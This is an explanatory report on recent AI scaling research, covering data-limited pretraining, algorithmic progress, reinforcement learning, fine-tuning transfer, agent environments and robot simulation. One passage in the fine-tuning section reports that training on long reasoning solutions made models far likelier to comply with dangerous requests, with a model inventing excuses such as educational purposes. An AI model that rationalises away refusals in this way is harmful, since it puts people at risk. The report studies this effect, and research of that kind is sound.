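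Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, explain much of this conflict. They trained models of 23 million to 361 million parameters for 1 to 16 epochs, and compared each repeated run with a single pass over the same text and with a single pass over an equal number of fresh tokens. In the second epoch, a repeated token was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh one. The average value of the repeated tokens fell to half that of a fresh token after four or five epochs in runs with up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs in runs with 300 tokens per parameter.

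The extra loss compared with fresh text was nearly proportional to

(R − 1) × N/U

where R is the number of epochs and U the number of unique tokens. A larger model therefore suffers more from repeating the same text, but not if its supply of unique text grows along with it. When Chai and Xiong gave every model the same text, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 at 127 million parameters to 4 at 2 billion.

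A fixed supply of text therefore limits how much compute is useful. For 500 million unique tokens, Chai and Xiong's fit gives the lowest loss at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs, which takes about 2.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Using more compute than this raises the loss, however the developer divides it between parameters and epochs. For a billion unique tokens, the best run takes about 1.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so doubling the text raises the useful compute almost fourfold.

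This limit applies to the one training recipe that Chai and Xiong used throughout. Kim and colleagues looked for the best recipe when compute is unlimited. They trained models of 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 200 million tokens of web text. Under the usual settings the models overfitted, meaning they memorised details of the training text and got worse on new text. The 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than the 600-million-parameter one, even with the number of epochs tuned for each.

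The remedy was much stronger weight decay, which discourages memorisation by pulling the parameters towards zero. The best setting for the larger models was about 30 times the usual one. With this change, the loss fell steadily as models grew, towards an estimated limit of 3.43, compared with a best loss of 3.75 under the usual settings.

Ensembles did better still. Kim and colleagues trained several models that differed only in their random starting points and the order of the data, and averaged their predictions. Three models of 300 million parameters each reached a lower loss than the estimated limit for a single model of any size. For an unlimited number of models of unlimited size, the estimated loss was 3.17, which the usual recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to reach, but that figure comes from extrapolating twice. The best ensemble they trained, with five models of 1.4 billion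 parameters each, did as well as the usual recipe would with 3.75 times as much text.

The ensemble takes far more compute than a single small model. At Chinchilla's ratio, a model trained on one pass over 200 million tokens has 10 million parameters and takes 1.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. If each of the ensemble's five large models makes 16 passes, as Kim and colleagues' tuning rule implies, the total is about 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, more than 10,000 times as much.

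Experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens suggested that the gain in data efficiency stays about the same at every scale. If so, it would only delay the shortage of text. If the need for text grows 2.2× a year, a fivefold gain would delay the shortage by about two years.

Some researchers had proposed replacing ordinary language models with diffusion models, which learn to fill in randomly hidden tokens and seemed to cope better with repetition. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, found that most of this advantage came from a weak baseline. With 100 million unique tokens and the usual weight decay, a diffusion model of 257 million parameters reached a loss of 3.60 and an ordinary model 3.88. Strong weight decay brought them to 3.48 and 3.42. (The diffusion figures are upper bounds, so the small difference that remains does not show which is better.)

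Xu and colleagues found that also training an ordinary model on partly masked text still helped a little, about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique data. They also found that the benefit of extra text grew with model size. The loss formula cannot represent this because it adds separate terms for parameters and data. A forecast that uses the formula for heavily repeated text will therefore be wrong even if its constants are right for fresh text.

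### Filtering and generating text

Better data selection can produce a more capable model with the same amount of computation. In *pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined seven public training recipes with seven public text collections, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models on the combinations with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. At the largest compute budget, replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text helped as much as using 12.0 times the compute, while the same change in recipe helped as much as using 3.7 times the compute.

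The 2019 collection held about 9 billion tokens from pages linked on Reddit. The 2025 collection, UltraFineWeb, came from scrapes of the whole web, and its makers trained a classifier to predict which pages would improve a model. The gains from the recipe and from the text were largely independent. The sum of a recipe score and a text score explained 88% of the variation in benchmark results.

The factor of 12 may shrink at larger scales. Patel and Han suggest that small models benefit more from careful selection because they have little spare capacity. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large run would have to repeat it many times, with the drawback that Chai and Xiong measured.

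In principle, generated text avoids that shortage. Kim and colleagues had a model of 300 million parameters write new text without a prompt, then trained a fresh model of the same size on a mixture of this text and the original 200 million tokens. The second model outperformed its teacher, reducing the loss from 3.57 to about 3.43. When an ensemble of eight models wrote the text, the new model reached a loss of 3.36. It kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage and took an eighth of the compute to run.

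These teachers were trained only on the original tokens, so the gain came from extracting more from that data. Kim and colleagues think the new model in effect forms an ensemble with its teacher. Earlier studies found that models deteriorate when trained on generated text, and Kim and colleagues credit the real text in the mixture with preventing this.

Kim and colleagues write that several groups have reported gains from having a model rewrite existing text. Patel and Han did not test rewritten or generated text, but they consider it a crucial open question whether such text can enlarge a collection without harming the model, because a fixed stock of text can only be filtered so far.

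### Improvements that grow with scale

The value of a better algorithm can also depend on how much compute the developer has. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) began by removing modern components one at a time from a transformer with 3.6 million parameters and measuring how much more compute it needed to reach a loss of 5.3 without each one.

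| Modern component | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling values before each layer instead of after | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimiser instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of token positions instead of the original method | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function instead of GeLU | 1.17 |
| Simpler rescaling formula (RMSNorm) | 1.09 |
| Choice of learning-rate schedule | under 1.05 |

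These gains do not multiply when combined. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer without four of the modern design choices. Multiplying the separately measured gains suggested that the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. One reason may be that components work best alongside others from the same period, so removing one lowers efficiency by more than that component contributes on its own.

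They then compared transformers with the LSTM, the leading design for language before 2017. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary, whereas a transformer can access every earlier token directly. The transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs 1.6 to 20.5 million, and both were trained on the same web text. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5.

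The gap widens because the curves have different slopes. Reducible loss fell as C^(−0.093) for the modern transformer and as C^(−0.067) for the LSTM. To match a transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or C^1.39. The ratio between the two grows as C^0.39, which is a factor of about 2.4 for every tenfold increase. The retro transformer's exponent was 0.089, close to the modern one, so the changes made since 2017 mostly shifted the curve without steepening it. (Liu and Gore's theory predicts this for language models in current use.)

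Gundlach and colleagues used these slopes to reconstruct algorithmic progress up to 2023, assuming that a typical leading model that year used 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. At that scale, moving from LSTMs to transformers sized by Kaplan and colleagues' rule gives a gain of 352×, and switching to Chinchilla's rule gives another 3.7×. Improvements whose value does not depend on scale add 2.6×, for a combined gain of about 3,360×. On a logarithmic scale, the first two changes account for 88% of this gain, and the transformer alone for 72%. An earlier estimate based on released models was 22,000×, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained, some of which could come from better data.

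The estimate's weakness is how far it extrapolates. The largest transformer in these experiments took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP by the 6ND rule, so the 2023 figure lies nearly five orders of magnitude beyond the measurements. Changing the difference between the two slopes by 25% in either direction, while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP, moves the total from 3,360× to as low as 485× or as high as 35,860×. The two scale-dependent changes still make up most of the total across this range. Kaplan and colleagues' mistake shows that settings poorly suited to small models can distort a slope, and Gundlach and colleagues concede that better tuning might improve the LSTM's slope.

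The models processed only 128 tokens at a time. Kaplan and colleagues, who used 1,024, found that LSTMs matched transformers on the first tokens of a passage but did worse on later ones, so a longer context would probably have widened the gap. The 3.7× for the switch to Chinchilla's rule was calculated from Hoffmann and colleagues' original constants. Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected constants give about 2.4×, which hardly changes the 88%.

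Gundlach and colleagues' results fit reasonably well with Patel and Han's. Both teams found modest gains from changes to the transformer since its early versions, at least at small scale. Gundlach and colleagues kept the text fixed, so their experiments could not detect the improvement in data that Patel and Han measured.

If much of the gain depends on scale, a laboratory with little compute benefits far less from the same published ideas. Gundlach and colleagues put the total gain since the LSTM at perhaps 20× at 10¹⁶ FLOP. A good idea may also look unremarkable in a small trial, so researchers need large experiments to recognise it. The measured rate of progress then also depends on which architecture is used for comparison. A series of increasingly large models with the same mixture-of-experts design improves by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but its advantage over ordinary transformers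 stays at 2×.

### From lower loss to other text and tasks

Kaplan and colleagues trained their models only on pages linked from Reddit, then tested them on books, Wikipedia and a general web scrape. As models grew, the loss on each source fell in parallel with the loss on the training distribution, and the gap between them widened very slowly. A model's loss on the other sources depended almost entirely on its loss on the training distribution, not on how long it had trained. This is encouraging for generalisation, but all of these sources are ordinary written prose, and the web scrape overlaps with the training data.

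Loss also predicted success on tasks fairly well when the training text stayed the same. Kim and colleagues chose their recipes by loss alone and ran three question-answering benchmarks only at the end. Models with lower loss made fewer errors, and the best ensemble beat the best model trained with the usual settings by 9% on average.

They also tried some of their methods on Llama 3.2 3B, a released model, by training it further on mathematical text. Before this training, it averaged 24.3% on three mathematics benchmarks. Training on 4 billion tokens with standard settings raised the average to 30.6%, and using smaller batches and repeating the text raised it to 35.8%. An ensemble of eight models reached 40.6%, slightly above the 39.2% from standard training on all 73 billion tokens. However, running the ensemble takes eight times as much compute as running one model, and they did not apply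 the improved settings to the full dataset.

Small differences in loss are a less reliable guide to task performance. Xu and colleagues' masking method reduced the loss of their largest model from 3.347 to 3.317, and the model improved on six of eight task measures. On one test of yes-or-no questions it gained 10.2 points, far more than such a small change in average loss would suggest. Although the average changed little, the loss fell by at least 1 on 6.6% of tokens and rose by at least 1 on 5.4%.

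Patel and Han found that at 10¹⁹ FLOP, the GPT-NeoX training recipe gave a lower loss than GPT-2's on a collection of educational web pages, but a worse benchmark score. They suspect noise in the benchmarks, since the NeoX recipe had scored better at smaller compute budgets.

Loss is harder to use when the training text changes, because each collection has its own lowest achievable loss. Patel and Han therefore compared collections by benchmark scores, which made the result depend on what the benchmarks covered. Models trained on The Pile, a deliberately varied collection that includes medical papers, computer code and legal opinions, scored much worse than those trained on the older pages linked from Reddit. Patel and Han think that little of what a small model learns from such material transfers to multiple-choice questions in everyday English. Programming benchmarks might have reversed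 the ranking.

*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, a 2025 essay, applies the same reasoning to released models. Alibaba's Qwen3 trained on large amounts of generated mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, while Meta's older Llama 2 trained mostly on lightly filtered web pages. The essay suggests that Llama 2 would probably still be better than Qwen3 at predicting obscure forum posts from 2008, a skill that no benchmark measures.

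## Experiments on reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Reinforcement learning lets developers keep using more compute after good text runs short, because the model writes its own training data. Developers also commonly use it to teach a model to reason at length before answering. The method works best on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions with known results or software that must pass a set of tests. Answers in law, planning or ordinary conversation are much harder to check automatically, so the value of this training depends heavily on whether gains in mathematics and programming carry over to other work.

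### The training loop

At each training step, the model writes several answers to each problem in a batch. A program checks them, usually giving a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in above-average answers and lowers it for those in below-average answers.

Suppose the model writes 16 answers to a problem and 4 are correct. The average reward is 0.25, so each correct answer counts as +0.75 and each wrong one as −0.25. If all 16 are wrong or all are correct, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts has only a 15% chance of getting at least one of 16 answers right, so it rarely learns from that problem.

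Writing the answers is slow because the model produces one token at a time. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) allowed up to 14,336 tokens per answer in most of their experiments. At 35 tokens a second, an answer that long takes nearly seven minutes. If each of the 7,400 steps in their longest run had to wait for one such answer, the run would take at least 35 days, however many chips it used. A larger cluster can generate more answers at once, but finishing the longest answer sooner requires higher serial speed.

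Khatri and colleagues reduced the time chips spend waiting by splitting them into two groups. One group generates answers continuously. The other updates the model's parameters and sends each new version to the first group, even in the middle of an answer. Some answers therefore come from a slightly outdated model, but this did little harm. The method reached about the same final performance as finishing a whole batch of answers before training on it, and it used less compute because chips spent less time idle.

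### Ceilings and speed

Khatri and colleagues found that success rates follow a curve that rises slowly at first, then steeply, and finally levels off:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R(C) is the success rate after training with compute C, and R₀ is the rate at the start. A is the ceiling that the rate approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

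The table applies the formula to three invented recipes, all with R₀ = 20% and B = 1. Compute is in chip-hours.

| Recipe | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (A = 50%, C_mid = 2,000) | 30% | 40% | 47% | 49% |
| Faster progress (A = 50%, C_mid = 1,000) | 35% | 44% | 48% | 50% |
| Higher ceiling (A = 60%, C_mid = 4,000) | 28% | 40% | 52% | 58% |

The recipe with the higher ceiling overtakes the faster one only at 8,000 chip-hours, so a researcher who compared them after 1,000 would reject it.

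When Khatri and colleagues raised the maximum answer length to about 32,000 tokens, early progress slowed but the performance ceiling rose. Larger batches had the same effect. The chips that wrote the answers and the chips that trained on them calculated slightly different probabilities for the same tokens, and using more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. But removing the more precise arithmetic from the final recipe, which included several other improvements, made little difference to a model with 8 billion parameters. As in pre-training, the gains from single changes don't simply add up.

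Starting from a better model also helped. A mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

The study took more than 400,000 chip-hours. Most runs trained the smaller model on about 52,000 mathematics problems and tested it on 1,000 others from the same collection, with the model answering each one 16 times. The longest run took 100,000 chip-hours, and a curve fitted to its first half closely predicted the second half. For the larger model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 chip-hours remained accurate up to 45,000. Estimated performance ceilings varied by about 2 percentage points between identical runs.

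These forecasts are good, but they extend only two or three times beyond the data. Reflection's reinforcement learning run for Beam took about 7 million chip-hours, 70 times as many as the longest run in the study.

The curve also flattens much sooner than the pre-training curve. Khatri and colleagues estimated B at about 2 for their final recipe. At that value, going from 10% to 90% of the total gain takes nine times as much compute. In pre-training, each tenfold increase in compute still removes about a third of the remaining reducible loss. To keep improving a model through reinforcement learning, developers therefore have to keep raising the ceiling, for example with a larger model, longer answers or new problems.

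Predicting when a run will level off is hard. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, fitted both this curve and a straight line on a logarithmic compute scale to the first 200 steps of two runs. The two fits were often almost indistinguishable. When the researchers continued training to nearly twice the compute, the run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the run on mathematics and programming levelled off. Forecasts were reliable for mathematics but less so for programming and planning.

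### From mathematics to other subjects

Khatri and colleagues also saw steady gains on AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, but AIME doesn't test transfer beyond mathematics. Cheng and colleagues tested transfer much more widely. They trained two models on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base had only been pre-trained, while Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT had also been trained to follow instructions. Each run had 200 steps of 512 problems, with 16 answers per problem, or about 1.6 million answers in total. The table shows scores in percent for 8 of their 18 benchmarks.

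| Benchmark | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 75.5 | 87.4 | 80.9 | 82.9 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 14.3 | 33.1 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.4 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| ToolUse (using software tools) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
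| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |
| CoQA (questions in conversation) | 11.8 | 53.6 | 52.3 | 78.6 |

Mathematics scores rose in every case but one, a drop of 0.2 points for Gemma on the OMEGA benchmark. On the 14 benchmarks outside mathematics, Qwen improved on eight and Gemma on four. The two models' scores moved in opposite directions on eight of the 14, although some of those changes were tiny. Both models trained on the same problems, so the starting model must strongly affect the results.

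Some of the increases probably have little to do with reasoning. Qwen's score on CoQA was very low before training, which suggests that it often failed to give its answer in the expected form.

Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training data raised its score on CodeContests, a set of competition problems, from 23.6% to 30.2%, and its planning score from 66.1% to 72.1%. But its scores for using tools and following instructions fell further.

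### How training changes the choice of strategy

Cheng and colleagues also let the models try each problem up to 1,024 times and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. After mathematics training, Qwen's first-try success rose on all six benchmarks in this test, but its success over 1,024 tries fell on three of them. On AIME 2024, first-try success rose from 16% to 33%, while success over 1,024 tries fell from 90% to 83%. For Gemma, first-try success rose on three benchmarks and success over 1,024 tries fell on four.

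AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the fall from 90% to 83% is a difference of two problems. With so many tries, some correct answers also come from luck. GPQA-Diamond is multiple-choice, so random guessing would eventually find almost every correct answer.

The pattern was different on BoxNet, a planning puzzle that the original Qwen model solved on 4% of first tries. Training raised this to 10% and raised success within 1,024 tries from 34% to 51%.

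Cheng and colleagues compared Qwen's answers to 240 questions before and after training. They sampled 16 answers per question each time and used a language model to sort them by method. The average number of methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, the original answers used three methods, while all 16 answers after training used the same one. However, 12.7% of the answers after training used a method that had not appeared among the original 16. Training may have created these methods, or they may have been too rare before training to show up in 16 samples.

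Cheng and colleagues explain both results with a mathematical model in which a language model first picks a strategy and then carries it out. Training favours every strategy that works on the training problems and preserves their relative odds. The preference carries over to new problems that the network represents as similar, whether or not those strategies work there. After long training, the chance of picking a valid strategy for a new problem is

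P₀(favoured and valid) / P₀(favoured)

where P₀ is the probability before training.

Suppose half the problems in a test require algebra, which the model uses 20% of the time, and the other half require listing every possible case, which it does 2% of the time. Training then makes the model use algebra every time. Its success rate rises to 100% on the algebra problems and falls to zero on the others, so its average first-try success rises from 11% to 50%. With 1,024 tries per problem, the original model would almost certainly solve every problem, but the trained model would still solve only half.

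Training can also widen the range of problems a model can solve. If it raises the probability of a rare but valid strategy from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the chance that the strategy appears in 1,024 tries goes from 10% to almost 100%. This could explain the BoxNet result even if training created no new strategies. But the mathematical model assumes a fixed set of strategies, so it can't rule out that training creates new ones.

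### The strength of the starting model

A model can also learn to reason by imitating worked solutions, a method called supervised fine-tuning. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* to study how transfer depends on model size. They trained four Qwen3 models in the same way on 20,480 mathematics problems, each with a long solution written by a larger model and checked for a correct final answer.

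The 14-billion-parameter model improved broadly, from 37.5% to 55.1% on programming, from 44.1% to 63.3% on graduate-level science and from 64.2% to 68.9% on following instructions. The 8-billion-parameter model gained 8.8 points on science but only 1.9 on programming. The 1.7-billion-parameter model improved slightly or got worse on every benchmark, including mathematics. It kept writing very long answers, which suggests that it copied the length of the solutions without learning the method. Larger models take more compute to pre-train, so these results imply that extra pre-training compute can make later training transfer better.

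Another experiment is better evidence that the method itself transfers. Ren and colleagues trained three models, including the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, on solutions to Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The solutions contain plenty of trial and error and checking, but no science or programming. The 14-billion-parameter model still gained 8.9 points on science and 6.3 on programming. On MATH500, it gained 13.7 points, while InternLM2.5-20B, a larger model with weaker reasoning, gained less than a point from the same data. The ability a model gains in pre-training therefore seems to matter more than its size.

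The length of training also affects the result. After one pass through the mathematics solutions, the 14-billion-parameter model showed little or no transfer on several benchmarks. Its scores outside mathematics often fell before recovering, and the broad gains appeared only after eight passes. When Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned the same Qwen model on similar solutions for a pass and a half, its programming score fell from 29.4% to 18.8%, possibly because they stopped training before the score could recover.

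Repeating solutions in training was surprisingly effective. With the same number of training steps and the same batch size, eight passes over 2,500 solutions gave 61.7% on AIME 2024, while one pass over 20,000 gave 48.0%. In pre-training, by contrast, repeated text helps at best about as much as fresh text.

Some of the transfer was harmful. Training on the long solutions made all three models that Ren and colleagues tested for safety much more likely to comply with dangerous requests. Training on the same problems with short solutions increased compliance much less. In many answers, the 14-billion-parameter model generated reasons not to refuse, such as that the request was for educational purposes.

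### Agents in unfamiliar environments

Transfer is harder when a model has to act over many steps. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by reinforcement learning in one of four text environments and tested it in all four. The environments were ALFWorld (household tasks), WebShop (an online shop), Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing boxes) and SciWorld (a science laboratory). The starting model had already imitated examples from every environment except Sokoban. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over the last part of training and three repetitions.

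| Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | 82.5 | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | 67.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | 49.8 | 13.0 |
| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | 38.2 |

Every model improved greatly in the environment it was trained in and got worse in the other three. ALFWorld and SciWorld involve similar kinds of manipulation, yet training in ALFWorld nearly halved the success rate in SciWorld.

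Liu, Guan and colleagues found that training in Sokoban and SciWorld did the least damage to performance in other environments. Both require long plans and give the model a lot of information at each step, while realism seemed to matter little. Four environments are too few to establish the cause, so the researchers also ran a direct test by adding irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to the descriptions during training. This raised the WebShop-trained model's score in ALFWorld from 17.0% to 25.8%, above the starting model's score. Its scores in Sokoban and SciWorld also rose, but remained below the starting model's.

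In *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*, Daixuan Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) obtained much better transfer. They gave models a sandbox, an isolated computer for running programs, handling files and downloading software. They trained the models on general reading tasks, with the documents stored as files that the models had to find and open.

After training, Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, improved in all seven areas tested in the sandbox. Its score rose from 32.5% to 53.3% in mathematics and from 49.3% to 63.3% in chemistry. Much of this came from learning to use the sandbox. Before training, the model scored 46.0% in mathematics without the sandbox, so having access to it had lowered the score. Training also reduced the number of turns it needed per task from 23.7 to 7.0. A 30-billion-parameter model that already used the sandbox well gained 12.2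 points on long documents and 3.0 on software engineering, but only 1.2 in mathematics, and got slightly worse in biomedicine and at following instructions.

Training in the sandbox probably transferred better because the same tools are useful in every subject. A model that has learned to search files and check its results by running a program can do so in chemistry as well as in mathematics. The four environments in the other study share far fewer actions.

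### More compute for each answer

A finished model can use extra compute by reasoning for longer or by making several attempts. Both use about the same compute per token, but separate attempts finish sooner because they can run in parallel. At 35 tokens a second, sixteen parallel attempts of 10,000 tokens each take less than five minutes, while a single line of reasoning with the same total of 160,000 tokens takes 76 minutes. Long reasoning therefore depends on how quickly the model can generate tokens in sequence, whereas repeated attempts need only enough total throughput to run at the same time.

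If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With 16 attempts, this is 81% when p is 10%, but only 15% when p is 1%. The early gains from extra attempts therefore come from the easier problems in a benchmark, and later gains come from harder ones. The table shows Cheng and colleagues' results for Qwen on AIME 2024, in percent.

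| Attempts | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 16 | 32 | 51 | 66 | 76 | 90 |
| After mathematics training | 33 | 54 | 67 | 74 | 79 | 83 |
| After mathematics and programming | 44 | 62 | 71 | 77 | 81 | 87 |

After mathematics training, one attempt did about as well as four attempts before it. For the trained model, the first 16-fold increase in inference compute added 34 points, and the next 64-fold increase added only 16.

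These figures count a problem as solved if any attempt is correct, which helps a user only if there is a way to identify the correct attempt. A proof checker or a set of software tests can do this, but most questions in everyday work have no such check. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, solved more than 90% of problems within four attempts on every corrected set of physics questions. It recommends the average score across attempts as a better measure of how reliable the model is on a single try. It also found errors in all six benchmarks it examined, so a score may stop rising because of errors in the answer key rather than the limits of the model.

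Tools can replace some of a model's reasoning. Daixuan Cheng and colleagues tested released models without further training. Access to the sandbox raised the 30-billion-parameter model's mathematics score from 26.0% to 41.5%, but the model used about four times as many tokens. Moonshot's Kimi-K2-Thinking gained 4.2 points while using 42% fewer tokens. In chemistry, DeepSeek-V3.2 gained 1.1 points while using six times as many tokens.

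Models also process tokens from a tool faster than they write their own, because the hardware can process the tool's tokens in parallel. Daixuan Cheng and colleagues measured the speed of four models and found that 37% to 51% of the tokens came from the sandbox, and that running the programs took less than 4% of the time.

### Where extra reasoning stops helping

Extra reasoning helps much less when the hard part of a task is seeing. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. In one, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants to test whether a model succeeds consistently.

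The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right across repeated runs and related variants, their average accuracy fell to 85.8%. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. More reasoning improved results on these questions far less than on text and symbolic tasks.

Models fail more often on the exam than on simple tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four attempts. This selection doesn't explain why reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text.

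A harder visual test gave a similar result. *Бенчмарк Humanity's Sixth Sense показал* (iXBT, 2026) describes a Scale Labs exam with questions about pictures and videos, such as whether a car will fit through a gap. The best of 25 models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6%, while people scored 93.1%. Scale Labs attributed 94% of the errors to missed visual details and 5% to faulty logic. Raising the reasoning budget to an average of 4,000 tokens per answer did not help and sometimes lowered accuracy.

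In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), six models at their highest effort settings attempted tasks that require repeated looking, such as counting tangled loops. The best, GPT-5.5, solved 9 of 85, while three people averaged 96%. Further reasoning in text cannot recover a detail that the network did not pick up from the image.

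## Experiments in simulation: practice faster than real time

A robot that practises in the real world gains only one second of experience per second, and a person has to pick it up when it falls. A simulator instead uses the position and speed of every part of the robot, and the forces on it, to calculate where everything will be a small fraction of a second later, then repeats the calculation. If each calculation takes less time than the interval it covers, the simulation runs faster than real time.

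A single chip can also run thousands of copies of the same simulated world at once, and the network being trained learns from their pooled results.

### Sixty-two years in an hour

*SmallSatSim* (Schwartz, Hansson and colleagues, 2026) measured simulation speed for a small free-flying space robot, with up to 4,096 copies running on one Nvidia A100 chip.

| Copies | Speed of each copy | Simulated seconds per second, in total | Experience per hour |
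|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 225 × real time | 225 | 9.4 days |
| 128 | 185 × | 23,635 | 2.7 years |
| 1,024 | 161 × | 164,992 | 19 years |
| 4,096 | 134 × | 547,112 | 62 years |

In the last row, 4,096 copies each run at about 134 simulated seconds per real second, producing some 547,000 seconds of experience every second. An hour of real time yields some 547,000 hours of experience, or about 62 years.

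The 62 years of experience are spread across many copies, each of which advances by only 5.6 days in that hour. In the benchmark, each run lasted 25.6 simulated seconds. A single continuous run of 62 years would take 101 days at the speed in the first row, however many chips the developer bought. At the same speed, an action whose consequences appear after a simulated month would take more than three hours to evaluate. Parallel simulation is therefore best suited to skills such as balance, where a mistake shows within seconds.

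The speed also depends on the simulated world being very simple. This version of the simulator doesn't model contact between objects, which matters little for a robot floating in empty space but a great deal for one that walks or grasps.

### Self-play and the first large projects

Board games were an early success because their rules are a perfect simulator. In self-play, a program plays against copies of itself, so it needs no human games to learn from and its opponent improves as it does. DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) began with random moves. It played 44 million games of chess in nine hours, using about 5,000 of Google's AI chips to generate them, and overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after about four hours. The same method mastered Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. DeepMind trained a new network from scratch for each game, so skill learned in one game did not need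 to transfer to another.

OpenAI then used self-play for Dota 2, a video game played by two teams of five. Its system gained about 45,000 years of experience in ten months, roughly 54,000 times real time, and beat the world champions in April 2019. It could handle only 17 of the game's more than 100 characters.

Later that year, OpenAI used about 13,000 years of simulated experience to train a network to turn a Rubik's Cube with one robot hand. A conventional program chose the turns. Unlike a game, a robot hand cannot be simulated exactly. The physical hand solved the cube in 60% of attempts when the solution took 15 turns, and in 20% for the hardest possible scrambles.

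### From the simulator to a real robot

The sim-to-real gap is the performance a controller loses when it moves from the simulator to a physical robot. Simulators get friction, motor delays and sensor noise slightly wrong, and a controller may learn behaviour that works only because of these errors.

The usual remedy is domain randomisation, which gives each simulated copy of the world different properties. One copy might have a slippery floor and another a heavier robot or slower motors. A controller that works in all of them is more likely to work on the real robot, provided that the real conditions lie within the simulated range.

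A wider range of simulated conditions is more likely to include the real ones, but leaves less practice for each. The bound for unfamiliar domains, error ≤ √(M × ε), gives an idea of the effect. If the real friction lies somewhere in one tenth of the range used in training, M is 10. If the same is true of five properties that vary independently, M is 100,000, and even with an average training error (ε) of 1 in 10,000, the bound guarantees nothing about the real robot. Controllers usually do much better than this worst case, because one way of walking can work on many floors.

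In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained controllers for two humanoid robots, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1, in 15 minutes on a single consumer graphics card. The controllers had to follow speed and direction commands on mixed flat and rough ground. During training, the researchers varied the robot's mass, the friction, the strength of its motor response and the delay before it acted. They also pushed the robot every 5 to 10 seconds, or every 1 to 3 seconds in the hardest version.

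The controllers then ran on the physical robots. In a separate experiment, four larger chips ran 16,384 copies to teach the G1 to imitate recorded human movements. The real robot then completed a dance of more than two minutes. These physical tests were demonstrations, and all the learning curves come from simulation.

The speed came only partly from running thousands of parallel copies. PPO, the standard algorithm for this work, uses each batch of experience for one round of updates and then discards it. Seo and colleagues tuned two algorithms that store and reuse experience. This helped most when rough ground slowed the simulator, because the network could keep learning from old experience. The researchers also cut the reward to fewer than ten terms, while other humanoid projects often use more than 20. On the same hardware, PPO learned much more slowly and struggled with the frequent pushes.

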